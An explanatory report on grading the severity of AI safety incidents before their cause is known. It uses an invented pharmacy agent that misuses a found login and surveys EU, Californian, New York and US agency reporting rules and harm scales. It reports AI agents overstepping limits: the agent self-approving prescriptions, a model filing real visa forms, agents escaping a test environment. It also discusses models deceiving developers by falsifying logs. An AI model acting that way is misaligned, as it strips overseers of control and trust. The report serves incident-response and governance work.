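# Grading the Severity of AI Safety Incidents and Evaluation Findings Before the Cause Is Known

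## What a severity grade is and why it comes before the cause is known

A severity grade is a level on an ordered scale that shows how serious an event or test result is, and so how fast and how strongly people should respond. Nuclear regulators, hospitals and computer security teams have used such scales for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that oversee them, now need them too, because AI systems have begun to do things that their operators neither asked for nor allowed. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued voluntary advice on such events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable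 systems. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies include severity scoring among the preparations an operator should make before anything goes wrong.

Someone usually has to assign the grade within hours, but finding out why the system behaved as it did can take weeks, and sometimes nobody finds out.

In an invented example, a chain of 300 pharmacies runs an AI agent (a language model that can operate software by itself) in each shop to draft repeat prescriptions overnight. A pharmacist must approve every draft before a dispensing robot fills it. One Saturday night, the agent in one shop finds a pharmacist's login in a shared folder and uses it to approve twelve of its own drafts. Eleven are correct, but the twelfth has ten times the right dose, and the robot rejects it because it exceeds the limit set for that drug. The engineer on call gets an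 alert. She can see the drafts, the login record and the rejection, but she doesn't know why the agent used the login.

### What people do with a grade

The engineer needs a grade first of all to decide whom to wake. On a four-level scale, with 4 the worst, the chain might let a level 1 wait until Monday but wake the chief pharmacist for a level 4. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) places severity levels in triage, the early sorting of real events from false alarms, where staff use them to send each alert to the right response process.

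Then she has to decide what to switch off. She could stop the one agent, the agents in all 300 shops, or the dispensing robots as well, but each wider stop leaves more people without medicine on Sunday. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, describes the same trade-off for real responders in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). A team may have to choose between killing an agent in the middle of a job, rolling a model back to an earlier version, and cutting off a document store that other systems depend on. A high grade justifies accepting the larger disruption. The three agencies lean towards stopping early. According to the National Law Review's summary, they advise operators to shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents.

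Next, the chain may have to notify the patients, the model's vendor and a regulator, and it has to decide what to tell the public. Some laws set these duties and their deadlines, and each law has its own definition of an incident. Where no law applies, the chain has only its own severity scale to guide these decisions.

### Severity, likelihood, risk, priority and blame

Severity is how bad an event is. Likelihood is how probable such an event is over some period. Risk combines the two, in the simplest version by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size.

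If the agent would misuse a login on one nightly run in 1,000, that comes to about two events a week across 300 shops. If it would do so on one run in ten million, the chain could expect one event about every ninety years. The risk is ten thousand times higher in the first case, but the severity of what happened on Saturday is the same in both. The engineer cannot tell which rate is right, so any likelihood she included in the grade would be a guess. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, writes in his abstract for NIST that a single incident gives little insight into the probability that it will recur.

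Another reason to keep severity separate from probability is that the levels of a severity scale only give an order. A level 4 is worse than a level 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the level by a probability gives a number with no clear meaning. Calculating risk requires an estimate of the harm itself, in deaths, money or days of lost service.

Priority is the order in which people do the work. If the label printers fail in forty shops on Sunday morning, the fault is low severity, but it comes first because the shops open at nine and the repair takes ten minutes. The agent is already off, so investigating that incident can wait until Monday without changing its severity grade.

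Blame is also separate from severity. It might fall on the employee who left the login in the folder, the manager who let the agent read that folder, or the vendor, but the overdose would have been just as large in each case. If staff expect the grade to also be used to judge them, they have a reason to argue for a lower one, and an engineer alone on a night shift will find it hard to resist.

### Incidents, near misses and evaluation findings

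An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went past a limit that someone had set for it. Saturday night's event was an incident because it broke the rule that only a pharmacist may approve a draft, although no patient came to harm. If the login had expired and the approval system had refused it, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. An evaluation finding is a result from deliberate testing that shows a dangerous capability, an unsafe behaviour or a weak safeguard. For example, the vendor might plant a login in a mock pharmacy, run the agent fifty times and see it use the login in three runs. Somebody still has to decide how serious that result is, even though the test involves no patients. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm, which here covers the pharmacist's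 approval, the robot's dose limit and the alert.

People in the field use these terms less consistently. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged "near harm" events, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm. Saturday night's event would enter the database but would probably fall outside the OECD's definition. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a broader definition. Before release, developers would write down the argument that their system poses no threat to national security, and they would then report as an incident any event that weakens a claim in it. Ortega notes that the US reporting regimes he compared, in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, cover near misses or early signs of harm. Computer security, an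 older field, also has no settled definition of a near miss. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real found the category unclear there and divided it into four types, according to whether a person or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive.

One official definition depends on the cause, which the engineer does not yet know. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a forged e-mail had told the agent to use the login (prompt injection), Saturday night's incident would not qualify. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for NIST, similarly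 distinguishes attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. So the engineer may have to leave the type of incident blank on her form for weeks, but she can fill in the severity at once, because ten times the right dose is equally dangerous whoever prompted it.

### Why the cause comes late

A root-cause analysis traces an event back to the causes whose removal should prevent it from recurring. For conventional software, this often means feeding in the same input, watching the same failure, finding the faulty line and correcting it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that incident response assumes deterministic behaviour, flaws that a patch can fix, and evidence in system logs and disk images, and that AI systems do not satisfy these assumptions.

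The same input may not produce the same failure twice. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so an agent that finds the same folder in two runs may open it in one and ignore it in the other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (Internal Report 8621, published 2 November 2026) collects the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to NIST, AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators struggle to reproduce incidents. NIST concluded that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete", as quoted by MeriTalk. A workshop report like this is good evidence that practitioners have this problem, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

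Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce. Suppose the engineer rebuilds the scene exactly and runs the agent 100 times. If the true rate is one in 1,000, she has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. She would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance, so she can conclude very little from 100 runs in which it doesn't appear. To rebuild the scene exactly, she also needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same files in the folder. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity calls this set of conditions a "reproducibility envelope". In his abstract for NIST, he warns that forensic work on agents fails unless the operator captured these conditions before the incident.

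The developer trained the model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs scored well, and whatever disposes it to use other people's logins is spread across many of those numbers. No programmer wrote an instruction to do this, so there is no faulty line of code to find. More training may suppress the behaviour in pharmacies but leave it intact in a warehouse.

She could ask the agent. It would probably give a fluent answer, perhaps that it understood approval to be part of its task. But the same model would produce that answer after the event, and it may not match the computation that led to the act. Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence because it came first, though it can also leave out what mattered. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga advises companies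 to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to keep their own logs out of the agent's reach. According to the National Law Review, the three agencies want operators to keep the reasoning traces, have humans verify the key facts, and cross-check those facts with models from a different family than the one that produced the incident.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can help somewhat in finding the cause. Researchers can identify internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, strengthen or suppress one of them, and see whether the output changes. This can support a limited claim, such as that some internal representation of "permission" contributed to a certain decision, but it does not reliably give the reason for an arbitrary action. Ortega wrote in March 2025 that no tool could dependably extract a "decision rationale" from a model, and he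 recommended access to a model's internals as a way to speed up an investigation that works mostly from inputs and outputs. Tools have improved since then, but an investigator still does better to treat their results as leads to test than as findings about the cause.

All of this depends on records, which often don't exist. James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as ephemeral and "often unlogged" in his abstract for NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* reports that an earlier NIST study of deployed systems found logs fragmented across distributed infrastructure. Where logs exist, the model's vendor or a cloud provider may hold them instead of the pharmacy chain. Prompts and outputs also contain patients' details, which gives the chain a reason to delete records an investigator would need.

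Late discovery makes this worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The TechRadar article describes a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 60 days would already have lost the logs of that incident.

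Part of the cause is sometimes known quickly. The engineer knows by Sunday that somebody left a login in a shared folder. According to the same article, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures and to faults in the software around the model. Its test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Such facts are worth acting on the same day and can replace part of a full analysis, but they don't show what the agent would do with the next login it found.

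### What a grader can see without the cause

On Sunday the engineer gives a provisional grade, which relies on incomplete facts and can be revised. She has three things to base it on.

She can grade the event by the harm it did. It did little or none, because the eleven drafts that went through without review happened to be right. On that basis alone, the event is a level 1.

She can also grade the event by its credible worst outcome, the most serious result it could plausibly have led to if nothing further had stopped it. Here, that is a patient taking ten times the right dose and dying, which points to level 4. This is the weakest of her three grounds, because deciding what is plausible requires judging what the agent might have done, and she does not know why it acted as it did. It is therefore unclear whether she should assume one wrong dose or one in every shop.

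She can also count the remaining safeguards, those that still worked after the event and stood between it and the credible worst outcome. The dose limit held after the pharmacist's approval failed. The technician who checks each bag at the counter doesn't count as a second safeguard, because that check compares the label with the draft. The agent wrote the draft, so both would have shown the same wrong dose. With only the dose limit left, the event seems closer to a level 3 than a level 2. The engineer can quickly look up whether the robot has a limit on file for every drug the chain sells.

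## What laws and official guidance ask a grader to decide, and by when

Most laws that cover AI incidents set a reporting threshold rather than a severity scale. Someone must notify an authority by a deadline only if an event crosses that threshold. So once the pharmacy engineer has her provisional grade, the chain's lawyer will also ask her whether anyone was harmed, whether the agent played a part in the harm, and when someone first noticed the incident.

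Whether the agent contributed to the harm is a question about cause, but a much narrower one than why the agent acted as it did. If a patient had died of the overdose, the login record and the robot's log would have linked the agent to the death by Sunday lunchtime. The chain could have reported this without knowing the agent's reasons. None of the rules below requires a company to finish a root-cause analysis before it files a first report, although the European ones require an investigation afterwards.

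### High-risk systems in the European Union

In the European Union, the main duty comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which covers "high-risk" systems, for example those that help to run a power grid or sort job applicants. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
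- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event is a serious incident only if it causes harm, so it does not count if every safeguard but one fails and the last one holds. What happened at the pharmacy on Saturday night would not count even if the pharmacy were in Lisbon and the agent were high-risk.

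The word "indirectly" widens the definition a good deal. If a tired pharmacist had signed the wrong draft herself because the agent's drafts were usually right, and the patient had died, the death would still count even though the agent contributed to it only through her decision.

The provider (roughly, the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) must report to a national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. If the pharmacy chain learns of the event on Sunday and the vendor first hears of it on Thursday, the vendor's 15 days could therefore run from Sunday. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must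 report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's interests across several member states.

Within these limits, the EU AI Act also requires the reporting period to "take account of the severity" of the incident. A report filed after fourteen days might be acceptable for a damaged warehouse but too late for a patient in intensive care. Grading severity early therefore helps even a company that cares only about meeting the legal deadline.

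Providers can dispute when the reporting period starts. An event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that has not yet worked out whether its system was involved can argue that it is not yet aware of one. The "reasonable likelihood" standard makes this argument harder but doesn't rule it out. For example, a death and a suspicious log entry together give a company enough to report, but a company that never opened the log may say that it had nothing to report.

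The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, which suits a provisional grade. But until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. This would rule out retraining the agent to see whether the behaviour goes away, though switching it off should be allowed.

Medical devices are an exception. If the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported through the medical device reporting system.

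It is unclear whom Article 73 currently binds. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, so its date may not have moved. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and if the rules that define those systems do not apply yet, it is hard to see who has to report. The duty probably has no practical effect until the new dates, though a company would want a lawyer to confirm that before relying on it.

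The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the draft's purposes for reporting, starting with early warning for authorities. A harm test serves that purpose poorly, because the authority hears about a fault only after it has hurt someone.

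Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) raise a different objection in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, arguing that the draft assumes one system causes one event. They point out that pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and prices rose, although no company had arranged it. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, so no single task was clearly a reportable incident.

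The criticism is aimed at the draft guidance. The Act itself is somewhat broader, since "directly or indirectly" can cover a harm with several contributors. But every grader still has to decide what counts as one event. If the agents in 300 shops each approved one slightly wrong dose, the engineer could record 300 trivial events or one serious one, and that choice would determine the grade. It is safer to group events that share a system or a method before comparing them with any threshold.

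### General-purpose models in the European Union

Article 55 of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus's new dates for high-risk systems do not affect it. It is the European duty that clearly matters today for developers of frontier (the most advanced) models.

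Article 55 gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, supplies them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives these time limits for a first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
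- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough for the two-day and ten-day limits to apply. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day category differs from the others because it can apply when nobody has been harmed. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer's security has failed, but any harm would come later. For this category, the European rules come close to a test of whether safeguards failed.

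The reporting deadlines also show why a company should not base a severity scale on them. A blackout must be reported sooner than stolen model weights, and stolen weights sooner than a death. A plausible explanation is that a quick warning lets an authority do more about a blackout or a theft still in progress than about a death that has already happened. If so, the deadlines reflect priority rather than severity.

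### California and New York

California's SB 53, dated 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A pharmacy chain that rents such a model has no duty under the law.

The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a late version of the bill, sets them out, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes the same four in the enacted law. Three of them require harm:

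- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The bill defined this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

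An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. According to the committee, the bill's backers narrowed several provisions to meet opponents' concerns, including by limiting certain categories to events that actually result in harm. As a result, a developer that discovers the theft of its best model's weights has no duty to report it in California until someone is hurt. The European code gives the developer five days to report the same theft.

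The fourth kind covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, and it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. For example, a model that falsified its activity log during ordinary internal use to hide its actions from a monitor could qualify on the day somebody found the false log.

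This part of the law is also the hardest to apply before anyone knows the cause. The developer can't call a log deceptive just because it is false. A model can write a false entry because a tool failed or because it misread its own output, and an investigator may need weeks to tell those cases from an attempt to hide something. Someone must then decide whether the episode shows a *materially* greater risk of more than 50 casualties. The definition gives no method for deciding this, so two careful graders could disagree about the same log.

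The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule requires the grader to judge what could still happen, but only for an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so an alarming near miss doesn't trigger it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report covers the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to explain why the model did what it did, and the developer can amend it later.

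New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it close to California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened. A company subject to both laws would do best to plan around the 72-hour deadline.

### The US agencies' "control incident"

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an AI system that compromise the operator's controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, and one event can be both. National Law Review lists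 examples from the document that don't involve hacking, such as operating physical machinery without permission or making unauthorised payments.

Hoefer applies the definition to a real case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. A harm test would leave almost nothing to report, but the case looks like a control incident under the agencies' definition, because the model left its practice environment and acted on a live government process without being told to.

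According to National Law Review, the agencies also define a "control near-miss", in which no incident happened but the risk of one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen. The grader still has to judge how close the event came to being an incident. The pharmacy agent that tried an expired login would probably qualify if its next attempt was likely to succeed, but probably not if it still had to get past three more controls.

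The definition of a control incident also includes the word "significant", so an operator has to judge severity to decide whether it has an incident at all. Operators also seem free to choose their own severity scale, so one company could treat as routine a fault that another calls significant. Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed the need for consistent terms to classify incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

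Attacks are hard to classify because the agencies' definition excludes anything an attacker directed, whether through a forged instruction or a backdoor planted in the model. Hoefer defends the exclusion on the grounds that an agent tricked by an outsider and an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted are very different events, even if they produce similar headlines. This is a good reason to record them separately in a database. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot, because organisations that deploy agents face both. For a grader, the difficulty is mostly practical, since it may take weeks to find the forged e-mail, and the same control has failed and the same damage is possible whether or not there was an attacker. It therefore makes sense to handle the event as a control incident until evidence of an attacker turns up, and then to reclassify it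 if necessary.

NIST may soon divide its general guidance on incident response in the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Responders who don't yet know the cause would have to start by consulting both parts.

The October practices set no deadlines of their own. Under them, operators should notify the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, meet any legal duties, and then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, said in October that developers must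 disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. It is unclear whether that demand is legally binding.

Firm federal deadlines may follow. A rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, and it was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The 72 hours would begin when the operator reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, even if it doesn't know the cause or isn't certain that there was an incident. A Senate bill would set a 72-hour limit for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

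*AI-IRS*, the incident response guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute, avoids the question of cause more directly. Because the reasons for an AI system's decisions may be unobservable, it proposes two other criteria, observability (whether staff can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). The pharmacy engineer could assess both on Sunday, since she can read the agent's actions in the login record and has already switched it off. The institute also warns that a company that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than it needs to.

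### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Certainty about cause | Harm or failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73; probably no practical effect before December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Reasonable likelihood that the system led to the harm; for a death, suspicion | Harm |
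| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55; days from the voluntary code) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type | Reasonable suspicion for infrastructure and deaths | Harm, except for cybersecurity breaches |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A link to the harm or, in the last case, a judgement that the model deceived its developer | Harm, except for deception |
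| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has happened | Mostly harm |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls; also near misses | None | No sign that an operator or attacker directed the action | Failed safeguard |

The legal deadlines in the table all depend on what a company knows, so a company that notices an incident late can also report it late without breaking the rule. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September 2026 and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but Anthropic would probably have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. These deadlines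 put pressure on companies to report incidents quickly, but very little pressure on them to look for incidents. A severity form should therefore record both when the event happened and when someone found it.

### One breach, two thresholds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

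The Californian answer is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53. A break-in that injures nobody does not meet the tests for stolen weights or loss of control, and it would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage to count as a catastrophe. The remaining test is deception, and to meet it the agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but that exclusion may not apply, since a test of hacking skill is not obviously such an evaluation. There was perhaps an argument for reporting, but it depended on the most contestable words in the law.

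The European code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, and an intrusion into another company fits it far more easily. OpenAI's notification does not prove that the event crossed a European threshold, because a company can notify out of caution. But a grader who began with the code would at least have found a category for what had happened. The event would be even easier to classify under the US agencies' definition, which appeared three months after the breach, if nobody had instructed the agents to leave the test environment.

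The officials' answer of "below the threshold" means that the event did not fit the definitions in one statute, which the legislature had narrowed largely to physical injury and catastrophe, so it should not be treated as a low severity grade. A company should record the legal result and the severity grade separately, and decide the grade first so that the lawyer's answer doesn't influence it.

### Whether to widen the net

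A GovAI brief proposes that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine those that are serious enough. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent, and plan fixes that someone then checks. The brief also recommends piloting "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection for candid early reports.

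The present rules partly cover internal use. California's form has a question about it, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries describe what a developer thinks could happen. A developer must report an actual incident during internal use only if it meets the ordinary definition. Article 73 covers only systems on the EU market, which leaves out a model still in training.

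The main evidence for a wider duty is how the recent incidents came to light. According to the brief, the public learned of them from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. These figures show that developers will disclose a good deal without a clear legal duty, but not how much they left undisclosed, and companies may have the most reason to keep quiet about the worst events.

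The volume of reports is a serious objection to requiring companies to report blocked actions. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and a safeguard blocks an out-of-bounds action in one of every 10,000, that company alone would have 100 blocked actions to report each day, or 36,500 a year. Few offices could read them all, and the important ones would be easy to miss. Many commenters on CISA's cyber rule made a milder version of this complaint, asking for lighter burdens, clearer definitions and fewer overlapping duties. The US agencies' definition of a near miss would filter out many blocked actions, because it requires a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. A regulator could also accept quarterly totals for routine cases and ask for individual reports only above a certain severity grade. That seems workable, but it depends on companies grading alike, and a company that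 wanted to file fewer reports could grade its cases lower.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a candid report may lay out which safeguards fell short, what the engineers knew and when the company found out. Those facts would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has reason to write less and to have a lawyer write it, which could make the first report on a near miss nearly useless for preventing the next one. California partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from its public records law, although the state can still share them with other authorities. A safe harbour would go further, but if it were too broad, a company could report its own negligence to escape the consequences. A narrower version would stop a court from using the report itself as evidence but still allow investigation of the logs and conduct behind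 it.

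## Grading by the harm done

The simplest way to grade an incident is to measure the harm it did and look up the matching level in a table. The grader counts the deaths, the injuries, the money lost or the people whose rights were harmed. Most of the legal thresholds in Europe and California use the same kind of measurement.

### The MIT and CSET scale

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a detailed public scale of this kind. It grades about 1,600 events from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker's developers took the list of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and added amounts to it.

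MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a full version with ten categories of harm, which it had given to experts who were forecasting the harm from 24 AI risks. Four of the ten have mostly numerical criteria:

| Level | Physical harm | Property damage or direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
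| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above | Global loss of privacy |

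On this scale, Saturday night's incident at the pharmacy is a level 1. If the patient had taken the overdose and died, it would have been a level 3, the same as an event that killed 99 people. Level 4 covers higher death tolls, up to a million. Levels this broad suit a database of everything AI does in the world, but a pharmacy chain that adopted them would hardly ever use the top two. The scale for financial losses also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall under any level.

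The other six categories, which cover infrastructure, the environment, harmful content, differential treatment, civil rights and democratic norms, rely much more on adjectives. For differential treatment, level 2 is "clear to systemic discrimination" and level 3 is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether the same biased hiring tool belongs at level 2 or level 3.

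Many incidents do more than one kind of harm. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level that applied, which makes sense only if a level 3 in one category is about as bad as a level 3 in another. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the tracker's rating tool, doesn't claim that the levels are equivalent. Under the highest-level rule, a leak of 2,000 people's identifiable records (level 3) outranks an error that leaves a patient permanently disabled (level 2). A company that uses the scale should therefore record a level for each category and note which one set the overall grade.

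The tracker has since grown to 13 categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists the additions as psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

### How a language model applies the scale

As Mylius describes the 2025 version, a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, reads the reports instead of a team of people. It first summarises the press reports on each incident and lists the harms by category. It then rates each harm in a separate request that includes only this list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Separating the steps keeps a headline's outraged tone from raising the grade, but any harm the model leaves off the list gets no grade. The tool stores a short justification for every decision so that a person can look into a strange one.

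Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points on the five-level scale is the difference between a broken leg and a mass-casualty event. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the incident reports were thin or inconsistent. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

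The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares the model's ratings with a consensus of human experts. It warns that language models sometimes invent details and that their ratings can cluster in a narrow part of a scale. The tracker's website now states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. But the article that should support this claim is still forthcoming, and another page of the site still describes a systematic validation as unfinished.

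*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar tool and a small check of it. People and a language model labelled the same incidents on two topics, injuries from autonomous vehicles and harm from chatbots. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Each topic had at most six human-human pairs and four human-model pairs, so the authors call the exercise a sanity check. One human matched the model perfectly on one label, but the authors set that result aside because the rater may have seen the model's answers.

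This level of agreement is enough for a model to sort a backlog of old incidents, but not for it to decide at night whether to wake the chief pharmacist. Even perfect agreement would only show that people and models grade the same news stories the same way, and the stories may be wrong.

### When nearly every incident gets the same grade

A severity scale is only useful if it separates incidents into different grades. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from disease surveillance to study AI incidents over time. One of its analyses weights 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity, using weights adapted from KABCO, a scale American police use for road crashes. KABCO's levels run from K (someone died) down to O (only property was damaged).

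| Level | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

Ninety-six percent of the incidents fell into the lowest two levels. Only one of the three substantial incidents was a collision, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The other two involved a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

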